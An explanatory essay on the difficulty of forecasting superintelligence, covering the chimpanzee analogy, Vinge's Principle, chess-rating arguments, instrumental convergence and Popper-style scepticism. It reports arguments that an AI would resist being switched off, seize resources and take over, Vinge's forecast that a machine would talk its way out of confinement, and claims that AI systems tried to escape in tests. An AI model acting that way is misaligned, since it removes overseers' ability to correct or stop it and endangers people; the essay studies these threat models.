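# Why it is hard to forecast a technology smarter than its creators

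## The chimpanzee analogy and the problem it illustrates

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but companies and governments already make plans that depend on what one would do, so people try to forecast its behavior. Unlike in weather or election forecasting, the forecaster is less capable than the thing being forecast, and may lack the ideas that a correct forecast would need. Writers on AI often explain this problem by comparing humans to chimpanzees. Suppose, for example, that someone asks a chimpanzee how a company's database will perform when the company has a thousand times as many customers.

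This is a fairly routine question for a software engineer. A program that looks for one customer in a table of a billion records by checking them one by one may need a billion checks, which takes about 17 minutes at a million checks a second. If the program keeps a sorted index, it can look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the customer, and repeat. This takes about 30 comparisons, because $2^{30}$ is slightly more than a billion, and doubling the size of the table adds only one more. Eventually one machine cannot hold all the data or answer everybody at once, so engineers copy the data onto several machines, which share the requests, and split it so that each machine holds only some of the customers. Every change then has to reach every copy, and when the network between two machines fails, the copies can disagree about what a customer owes.

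The chimpanzee lacks the concepts it would need to think about this problem. It has no concept of number that would distinguish a million from a billion, of a record (a mark that stands for a person who is somewhere else), of a machine that follows instructions, or of a network that carries messages between machines. A patient teacher who took it into the server room could teach it only what it can sense, such as the warmth and the hum. No single lesson would fill the gap, because these concepts rest on others. A record, for example, presupposes writing, which presupposes language.

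### Three kinds of ignorance

People say "nobody knows" about different kinds of ignorance. An engineer who is unsure whether the database will handle the Christmas rush can state the question, explain how a test with simulated traffic would settle it, and give odds in the meantime. A clerk who has kept a paper card index for thirty years has never wondered what happens when two copies of the same card disagree. He understands numbers, records and copies, so one sentence would make him see the problem, and he might even have good ideas about it. The chimpanzee couldn't understand the question however it was explained, because it lacks the concepts needed to state it.

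Probabilities work well when a forecaster knows the question but not the answer. They work less well when she hasn't thought of the question, though she can hold back some probability for "something nobody has thought of", much as a bridge designer adds a safety margin. If she lacks the concepts needed to ask the question, it is unclear how large that reserve should be or which outcomes she should spread it over. She also cannot easily tell whether she has overlooked a question, like the clerk, or lacks the concepts to ask it, like the chimpanzee, because in either case she would not notice that anything was missing. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over which of these positions humans are in.

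Even so, the chimpanzee could have had grounds for worry without knowing about databases. If a chimpanzee in the distant past could reason about the things it did understand, such as food, territory, rivals, and fights in which the stronger group gets the fruit trees, it might have noticed newcomers who made better tools and cooperated in larger groups. It could rightly have feared that they would one day take its forest, without any idea of farming, chainsaws or the price of timber. It needed to believe only that the newcomers would become able to take the forest and that they would want something in it.

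Capability is what a system can do, as distinct from what it aims at. A mechanism is the particular sequence of causes that would produce an outcome, in this case roads, saws and a market for wood. The chimpanzee would have had a rough sense of the newcomers' capability and a guess about their aims, but no idea of the mechanism. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a similar state of mind, in which someone is unsure what a smarter agent will do but more confident of the result.

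The chimpanzee's fear would have been crude, though. It could not have dated the loss or foreseen the zoos, laboratories and nature reserves. Its guess about aims is also the weakest part of its reasoning, and people who use the analogy today make different guesses. Elon Musk told the interviewer Walter Isaacson in August 2026 that humans could hardly expect to control digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence, just as chimpanzees cannot command humans. But according to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Musk added that such an AI might have little interest in ruling people, since people mostly leave the chimpanzees in the forest alone.

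### Where the comparison comes from

The database is only an illustration, but similar warnings have a long history, though they do not all make the same claim. An early one came from Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and to take control at some point.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave a reason why the gap might open quickly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and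 concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Most of the argument follows from Good's definition, but the intelligence explosion needs the further premise that each improvement helps with the next one by more than the remaining problems get harder. A machine that took fifty years to design a slightly better successor would satisfy the definition without causing an explosion. If the premise holds, it creates a serious problem for forecasting. Machines do the designing after the first round, so anyone who wants to predict the third machine has to predict what the second will think of.

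Good did not claim to know how the intelligence explosion would end. In a 1959 lecture that Stafforini excerpts, he wrote that it might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. His 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a sentence that people who quote the paper usually leave out. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes this to mean that Good feared humanity would destroy itself without one. jefftk also notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, and concludes, unlike Good, that humanity should not rush.

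Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that the prospect of smarter minds limits what we can predict. Early in his career he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that, as Arbital quotes it, began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is brilliant, but can't come up with plans that only someone smarter than the author would think of. Vinge concluded that extrapolating from past patterns fails once minds smarter than ours are involved.

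Vinge (1993) developed the problem behind the rejected story into a general thesis in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He reported that writers who tried to describe future technology in detail increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Vinge attributed this to a coming event he called the Singularity, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. His only guide to its aftermath was analogy, chiefly with the rise of humankind among the animals. His notes for a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), make the stronger claim that what follows the Singularity is as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term thinking about it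 impractical almost by definition.

Vinge's 1993 essay makes several predictions about what lies beyond the wall, so in practice he did not treat it as fully opaque. He predicted that a superhuman machine would talk its way out of confinement, and that it would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also thought physical extinction was one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening one. These predictions are about broad outcomes, like the chimpanzee's fear for its forest, and Vinge thought nobody could predict the details.

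Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that superintelligence would be dangerous, focused the comparison on the size of the gap between superintelligence and humans. People usually picture a scale of intelligence that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) draws a longer line, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the last two almost touching. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, so Yudkowsky considered the difference in design between them tiny next to the difference between either and a chimpanzee. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

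If Yudkowsky's spacing is correct, forecasters may get very little warning. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* illustrates this with invented dates. An AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander recalled finding the argument really convincing at first. It assumes that a small difference in brain design means a small step for a machine, and that intelligence lies on a single scale. Russell rejects a single scale for AI because a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. These examples have dated, since newer systems do some of both, but a machine's abilities can still be uneven, so forecasters have reason to ask which abilities are meant when AI is predicted to be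 "smarter than us".

Tim Urban gave a version of the analogy in an essay on the blog Wait But Why (2015). A chimpanzee can become familiar with humans and with skyscrapers, Urban wrote, but it will never understand that humans built the skyscrapers. To the chimpanzee, anything that large is part of nature. Urban distinguished the speed of thought from its quality, and argued that a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster would still lack the parts that support complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. Vinge had made the same point by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would add up to any human insight. By Urban's reasoning, a machine whose thinking was only slightly better in quality than ours could do things that people would not understand even if the machine tried to explain them. He concluded that there is "no way to know what ASI [artificial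 superintelligence] will do" or what the consequences for people will be.

The skyscraper example does not fully support that conclusion, because an animal that cannot understand how a building went up may still understand that its trees are gone. Urban himself went on to make a strong claim about consequences, forecasting that superintelligence would probably bring humanity either extinction or something close to immortality. The premise can also be disputed. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, relays the objection that future technologies will still obey the laws of physics and that people can model them with economics, game theory and information theory.

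Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses gorillas rather than chimpanzees to make a point about power. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes his description of the "gorilla problem": around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans do. People would likewise have to find a way to keep power, forever, over machines more powerful than themselves. This problem is separate from that of understanding the machines. A gorilla that understood logging perfectly would still lose its forest, and an airline's owner can ground the fleet without being able to explain a jet engine. Showing that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible therefore does not show that it would be uncontrollable.

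The commentator Mike Brock (2026) makes a related objection to all such comparisons in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. He says that the gorilla comparison suggests helplessness without establishing which capacities would make people helpless. To do that, someone has to identify what the machine can do and explain, at least in outline, how those abilities turn into power over people who may resist. This is a fair demand of anyone who offers the ape as proof, but it is less clear whether a forecaster could ever meet it in full, since a chimpanzee with good reason to worry about humans could not have identified their abilities or explained the threat either.

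### Two opposite conclusions

People draw opposite conclusions from the same animal, depending on whether they have its forest in mind or its ignorance of the database.

Those who think of the forest conclude that humanity should expect catastrophe, meaning an outcome that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends its control over its future. Yudkowsky holds this view in its strongest form. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport recounts an interview in which Yudkowsky compared people to ants whose heap is on the site of a planned skyscraper. The builders have nothing against the ants but don't consider them, so a capable agent with a use for the ground can do harm without being hostile. Russell gave a more guarded warning in February 2026, specifically about extinction. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reported Russell's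 view that the race between companies could put human survival at risk, which is a much weaker claim than that everyone will die.

Some sceptics conclude that people should ignore talk of superintelligence. They argue that if nobody has the concepts to describe what a superintelligence would do, a forecast of extinction is as uninformative as a forecast of paradise, and time is better spent on problems that people can describe. Other sceptics reach the same conclusion because they doubt that a superintelligence will ever exist. One sceptical conference talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016), begins with an earlier fear about a new technology. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and they trusted the answer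 because they understood the physical laws involved fairly well, whereas nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

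## The view that outcomes can be foreseen when methods cannot

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, agree that nobody can calculate what a superintelligence would do. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years. They argue that people can still make one important forecast, about where a superintelligence's actions would lead, because a capable agent tends to get what it aims at. It is close to a matter of logic that the actions are unpredictable, but the claim that the result is predictable is an empirical one, which holds up well in chess and needs extra premises elsewhere.

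### Why the moves are unpredictable

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Suppose a spectator could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position. She could then play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves herself. If she can't play that well, there must be positions in which she can't predict its move.

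Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Even Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it better at chess than they were.

Arbital adds the condition that the predictor works "without machine aid". One reader objected that anybody could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get every move right. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue calculated 200 million moves a second (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*). A person who calculated one move a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work, and over a thousand years to reproduce a three-minute turn. A person with a fast computer could keep up, but only by running a second Deep Blue. Predicting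 a superintelligence this way would mean building it.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents much the same reasoning in the form of a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

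The proof works if "accurately" means predicting every decision, in every situation, unaided and in time to act on it, but not if it means anything much weaker. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, but this doesn't make the beginner a grandmaster. A person might also know what a superintelligence will do next because it has told her, and she could copy the decision without being any smarter. Most importantly, the proof doesn't apply to predictions of results. A beginner who predicts that the grandmaster will win can't use that knowledge to win games herself, because she still doesn't know which moves to play. She would have to predict the grandmaster's moves to gain the same skill, so there is no contradiction in a weaker player predicting the winner.

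Yampolskiy claims only that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions. He allows that they can do better than chance, and that they can typically predict the system's overall behavior without knowing the steps in between. He also cites Rice's theorem, which establishes that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will show a given kind of behavior. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs.

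Yampolskiy also discusses a more encouraging result about cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of them, the only way to find the exact state after a million steps is to run all million. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could still predict the large-scale behavior of some such systems with a model that left out the small details.

### Why the winner is predictable

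What Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty also includes confidence about the result. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the chess program Stockfish 17 in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book. If they played against it, they could not predict its moves, but they could easily predict that it would win.

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts a number on this confidence. A player whose rating is $d$ points below the opponent's has an expected score of

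$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, work out some values: about 36% for a gap of 100 points, 24% for 200 and 15% for 300. At 800 points the exponent is 2, so the expected score is 1/101, or just under 1%. The weaker player could achieve that by drawing two games in a hundred and losing the rest. Regan and colleagues note that lower-rated players actually score a few percentage points better than the formula predicts, so the 1% is only a rough guide.

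The weaker player can still guess many individual moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), a strong version of Leela, a neural-network chess program, chose the same move as human players 40% of the time, and the best version did so 46% of the time. The players were rated from 1100 to 1900, which runs from beginners to strong amateurs. So an amateur who guessed that Leela would choose the same move as her might be right about two times in five. Masters presumably agree with engines more often, but the rate depends on the positions as well as the player. Regan and colleagues point out that in some positions only one move avoids a quick defeat, and any reasonably skilled player will find it.

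Leela matched the humans' moves 40% of the time whether they were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. If these ratings follow the Elo formula, the 1100 player would score about 1% against the 1900 player, although both agree with Leela equally often. Agreement on single moves is therefore a very poor guide to who will win. It is also almost no help in predicting a whole game. In the human games that Regan and colleagues analyzed, each side made about 35 moves after the opening. A forecaster who was right 40% of the time, independently on each move, would get all 35 right about once in 85 trillion games. At 90%, she would do so about once in 40 games.

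These calculations are most reliable when both players are humans or both are programs. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a closed pool of players would not change any forecast. Humans get their ratings mainly from games against other humans, and engines from games against other engines, so the two scales may have different baselines. Regan and colleagues instead estimated ratings from the quality of the moves, and put the programs in a 2013 engine championship at about 3,083. Against a program with that rating, a grandmaster rated 2,800 would have an expected score of about 16%, far more than 1%.

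Engines have become much stronger since. Bilalić and colleagues report that even by the early 2000s, top players said they could no longer outmatch the best programs on ordinary PCs. The forecast that the engine will beat an ordinary player is therefore secure, even though the exact percentage is uncertain.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A person can be unsure of every move in a game but sure of the result, even though the moves alone produce the result. A thought experiment on Arbital shows how. Before each of Deep Blue's turns in a chess game against you, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5%, and your probabilities will still be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move by lottery, using the probabilities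 you wrote down for Deep Blue. On any single turn you have the same expectations about both players' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Suppose that in each position you put a total of 5% on moves that would lose the game at once, because you can't see that they are bad. Your 5% expressed your ignorance about which moves were good, but RandomBlue actually plays the losing moves 5% of the time. Over 35 moves, its chance of avoiding them all is $0.95^{35}$, or about 17%, so it loses roughly five games in six this way. Deep Blue can see that these moves lose and doesn't make them.

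A surprising move should also change your forecast of the outcome in opposite directions, depending on which player makes it. Suppose you gave a probability of 1% to a move that leaves the queen undefended, and your opponent makes it. If the opponent is RandomBlue, it randomly picked a move you had good reason to think was bad, so you expect to win sooner than before. If the opponent is Deep Blue, it chose the move that it estimated had the best chance of winning, so it must have rated this move above the one you thought was best. Your favorite might have been worse than you thought, but that alone wouldn't put the queen move ahead of all the others. Most likely the move has a strength that you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner.

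A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not hold both sets of beliefs. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(m_i \mid m_1, \dots, m_{i-1})$$

If you give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same move probabilities in every position, you must also give them the same probability of every complete game, and so the same chance of winning. To notice that this conflicts with your belief that Deep Blue is more likely to win, you would have to multiply the move probabilities in every possible game and add up the results for the games Deep Blue wins. Bilalić and colleagues cite an estimate of $10^{120}$ possible games. Since nobody can do this calculation, people keep a rough set of beliefs about the moves and a separate, better-supported belief about the winner. Yudkowsky and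 Soares similarly explain in their supplement that the rules of chess determine the consequences of each move, but no mind can survey them all, and the stronger player knows more of them than you do.

Confidence about the winner therefore has to come from something other than forecasts of the moves. With Deep Blue, it came from the machine's record in past games and from its programmers, who knew they had built it to search for wins. A superintelligence would have no such record. Its makers might not know what it was searching for either, because today's developers shape an AI system by training it rather than by writing its goals into the code. The forecaster needs another way to work out what it would aim at.

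### Predicting an agent whose goal is unknown

Yudkowsky and Soares fill this gap with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Arbital illustrates it with explorers who find a giant alien machine. They don't know what the machine is for, but they can guess that its pipes are made of hard metal to keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables are there to carry power efficiently, because these things are useful for almost any purpose.

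MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, applies this idea to superintelligence. Companies want AI that can complete long and difficult projects. Such projects run into surprises, so an AI can complete them only if it keeps working toward its target when something gets in the way, much as Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. Almost any target is easier to reach with more energy, more computers and more control over events, and harder to reach if the AI is switched off or given a different target. Even without a survival instinct, an AI whose only goal was to move a ball up a hill would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because being switched off would make the ball less likely to reach the top.

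MIRI then argues that these common means would put a superintelligence in conflict with people. Humans depend on air, water, food and sunlight, whose matter and energy the machine could use for something else. People could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, so the first would have a reason to remove them. Even if the machine ignored people, the waste heat from its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable if that industry grew fast enough. MIRI therefore expects extinction, even though it considers it hopeless to guess the machine's final goal. It points out that nobody watching human evolution could have predicted that people would prefer their ice cream frozen to melted.

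In a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares called instrumental convergence "a central part of the argument". The host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that people often decide they have enough of something and stop. Soares replied that people who have had enough of their careers usually want something else, such as time with their families. He said many people seem unambitious only because they lack the power to get more, and would still have wishes if they were offered a genie. He agreed that a lazy AI is possible, but said companies wouldn't find it profitable and would train the laziness out.

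The last reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI could work very hard on a goal that has an end. If it wants a particular bridge finished by June, more steel helps only until the bridge is built. MIRI could answer that the AI would still want to insure against failure, by guarding the bridge or repeatedly checking that it was finished. But then the forecast depends on how far the AI would take these precautions. Instrumental convergence is a better basis for predicting that an AI would seek more resources and try to stay on than for predicting how far it would go in doing so, and whether humans go extinct depends on how far it goes.

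An agent also has to know enough about its situation to see that these means exist. Stockfish plays chess far better than any human but does not resist being switched off, because it searches only over chess moves. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls the knowledge Stockfish lacks "big-picture strategic awareness", which includes knowing that the AI runs on a computer and that people can turn the computer off. Soares told Greenberg that some AI systems had already tried to escape in laboratory tests, though he said it was hard to tell how much of this was role-play.

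People who agree that a capable agent's aims help predict the outcome can still expect very different futures. Yampolskiy quotes a comment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the Singularity. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and MIRI uses the same sort of reasoning about resources. But he also suggested that its creators could influence its values, so one might predict the world after the Singularity by asking what the creators will value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe because they think nobody currently knows how to train a superintelligence to have the values its creators want, a belief that Vinge's Principle does not support.

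### Easy calls and hard calls

According to Yudkowsky and Soares's *Resources for Introduction*, the 2025 book opens with a discussion of which forecasts are possible, under the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage from the book that gives two examples of easy calls. Nobody knows which numbers you will choose in tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt because almost every path its molecules could take ends with the ice melted, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go.

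*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats many questions about superintelligence as hard to predict. Adler's review, which shares the book's title, lists when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will need a new approach beyond today's language models, and what steps it would take to outwit and kill people. Soares gave Greenberg a similar answer when asked what the last weeks before a takeover would look like. He said he can predict that Magnus Carlsen would beat a six-year-old at chess, but that it is much harder to predict what the board would look like just before the end.

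The book nevertheless includes a story about an AI that takes over and kills everyone. *Resources for Part II*, another page of the supplement, says the story is not a prediction, because a path soon becomes unlikely when it involves several choices, even if each is plausible. If each of a story's ten turns has an 80% chance of being right, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of being right. It argues that the ending is more predictable than any one path because many other paths lead to it.

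Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed every forecast it describes. The list includes the forecasts that Stockfish will beat you, that artificial minds will exceed human ones, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and that it would use the Earth in a way that leaves no survivors. It also includes the forecast someone could have made in 1972 that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed, but she survived.

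The evidence for these forecasts varies greatly in quality. Physicists can show that the ice has melted in almost all possible arrangements of the molecules, and a lottery company can say how many tickets it has sold. Nobody has a comparable count for the goals of a superintelligence. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be very bad for people. It also argues that good and bad outcomes aren't equally likely just because both are possible, as a lottery player who will either win or lose doesn't have a 50% chance of winning.

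MIRI is right about the even odds. But a lottery draws its numbers at random, whereas companies train AI systems to behave in particular ways. The share of possible goals that are bad matters only if developers have little control over which goal training produces. MIRI argues that they have very little, and compares training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food that now leads them to eat junk. Soares adds that people later invented birth control. This is a serious argument, but the chess example doesn't support it, because Stockfish has the goal its programmers chose.

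Quirk accepts that artificial minds will eventually far exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He is less persuaded that it would decide to do so, or that it would fail to serve its creators, though he thinks the danger is already great enough that nobody should build one. The chess argument is good support for the forecasts he accepts, which are about capability, while the ones he doubts are about aims.

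A review on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, also treats the book's thesis as unproven. The reviewer thinks we don't yet know how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in a takeover, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. MIRI's research leaders are far more confident, and put the probability of human extinction at more than 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon.

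### What the argument requires

A forecaster needs good reason to think that an agent is competent at a task before predicting the result without predicting the moves. Strange moves are not enough to show competence, since RandomBlue's moves are also hard to predict and it loses. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital on how an AI could baffle people simply because it searches among options that humans find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

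Foreseeing the outcome also requires the agent's aims to stay steady. Stockfish plays to win regardless of its opponent. MIRI expects the same persistence from superintelligence because long projects demand it, and that seems plausible for any system that can run such projects without supervision. It fits less easily with Soares's description of present systems, which he called a "big, tangled, huge mess" of drives left over from training. He suggested, for example, that chatbots invent court cases in legal documents because the result looks more like a lawyer's work than "I don't know" does. If a system's drives conflict, there may be no single outcome to forecast. Soares fears that such drives would do much more damage in a smarter system, which could invent new ways to satisfy them, but that is a forecast about how the drives develop as AI improves.

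Finally, skill has to decide the outcome. A genius does no better than anyone else at roulette. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could at best draw against them. Vinge's Principle also fails there, because a person who knows the best move can predict it. The argument applies in rich domains, which have too many possible strategies for a human to survey. Arbital adds that extra computing power must keep finding better strategies. This excludes problems with only one good solution, where near misses are no better than other attempts and so can't guide the search.

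Even a simple game can become a rich domain if the players can act outside its rules. Arbital notes that noughts and crosses against a human opponent is a different problem from noughts and crosses on paper, because the opponent might be bribed or distracted. MIRI similarly thinks that the real world favors the smarter side more than chess does, because it offers far more options than any defender could think of in advance. But the attacker also has fewer guarantees than in chess, because it doesn't know all the rules and can't see the whole situation.

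## The view that forecasts of catastrophe deserve little weight

Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe without claiming to know how it would happen. Other writers are just as unsure of the mechanism, but they argue that people who can't foresee what a new technology will make possible can't foresee where it will lead either. They conclude that people, and especially governments, should give forecasts of catastrophe little weight. Few of them claim that AI is safe. The argument is older than the debate about AI, and its best-known version was a reply to Marxism.

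### Popper's argument about knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which people can predict its future course. One of his targets was Karl Marx, who expected capitalism to give way to socialism as surely as a bud turns into a blossom. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the steps as Popper summarized them in his preface. The core of the argument is:

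1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.

Knowledge clearly influences history. Antibiotics changed the world in ways no one could have forecast before their discovery. McDonough's other example is Thomas Malthus's failed forecast of catastrophe. Malthus reasoned from finite resources and a growing population that mass starvation would soon be inevitable, but he couldn't know how much farmers would later learn about producing food.

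The claim that knowledge is unpredictable needs more defense. Popper argued briefly that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had a formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with an example. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. Her companion asks what a wheel is, so she describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. She then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because she has just invented it. MacIntyre thought this kind of unpredictability was a "central feature of human life" (quoted in Blakely, *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle*), and he used it to argue against managers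 and experts who claimed to have a science for steering society.

The argument becomes stronger if machines start making the discoveries, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

The wheel example leaves room for less specific forecasts. The Stone Age forecaster can't describe the wheel without inventing it, but she could still predict that people will find an easier way to move heavy loads. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build it. Its main objection is that Popper's short argument is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, nobody knows it now, but this doesn't establish that there will be any. Similarly, students can't answer exam questions they don't know the answers to, but that doesn't show that their exam will contain any. The article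 still predicts that unforeseen discoveries will influence history, because they always have. That is a good reason, but it comes from experience, which also includes some successful forecasts about the broad effects of discoveries.

The last step is open to a similar objection. Even if nobody can predict the whole course of history, somebody might know one thing about it. Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher much more sympathetic to Marx than Popper was, complained in *Historical Laws* (1959) that he often couldn't tell who had held the theory Popper was refuting. Yudkowsky and Soares could make the same complaint, since they claim to know one result, not the course of history.

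Social scientists rarely aim at exact predictions. According to Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, by successful prediction they mean a rough forecast that holds with some probability. Lohse discusses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two types of residents live on a grid. Each resident objects only if more than, say, 70% of their neighbors are of the other type. Starting from a random arrangement, the residents keep ending up in separate neighborhoods, although none of them wanted to live apart. Nobody can deduce this segregation directly from the rules, but it can be forecast by simulating the moves on a computer.

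Schelling's forecaster, however, knows the rules the residents follow. Popper worried that new knowledge changes the rules, and a forecaster of superintelligence has to guess the rules from systems that may work quite differently.

Popper accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. McDonough gives the example of predicting that specific tax cuts, in a precisely described economy, will produce growth of 2–3% over the next year. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional forecast, so Popper's argument doesn't automatically exclude it. But nobody has built the machine or can specify in detail how it would be made, so the condition is much vaguer than any an economist would use to forecast growth.

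McDonough also points out that Marx may have helped prevent the revolution he forecast, because capitalists could read his books, learn where their system was weak, and change it before the workers revolted. Warnings about AI could likewise lead governments to prevent a catastrophe, which would make the forecast false but very useful. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who says that doom is certain, but not to ignore the warning.

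In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from a good explanation, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. An astronomer can predict an eclipse, but someone in 1900 could only have prophesied about the energy supply of the year 2000, because people had not yet conceived of nuclear power and so could not judge how likely it was. Deutsch thinks prophecy is biased toward pessimism, because people can see the problems they have but not the solutions they have yet to invent. Malthus, for example, did not foresee how much food production would grow. The bias is less clear for a new technology, because the ideas still to be discovered include new dangers, as nuclear weapons were for people in 1900, as well as new remedies.

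### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen applied this way of thinking to AI in his March 2023 essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, and it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He concluded that people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of radical new technologies, but not the medium-term or long-term effects. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats extinction as a distant possibility, like every other specific future that anybody can imagine.

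Cowen also suggested why intelligent people become convinced of the danger. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and he thinks destruction is also easier to describe. Explaining how a society would hold together after a great change requires saying how its many parts would fit, while "boom" is enough to explain how it would end. He therefore expects people who start from a blank slate and keep arguing to grow more pessimistic, and he thinks the arguing gives them the illusion that the future is predictable. He was especially suspicious of a nine-part argument built on eight new concepts from an eleven-year-old discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where Yudkowsky and others developed many of their ideas.

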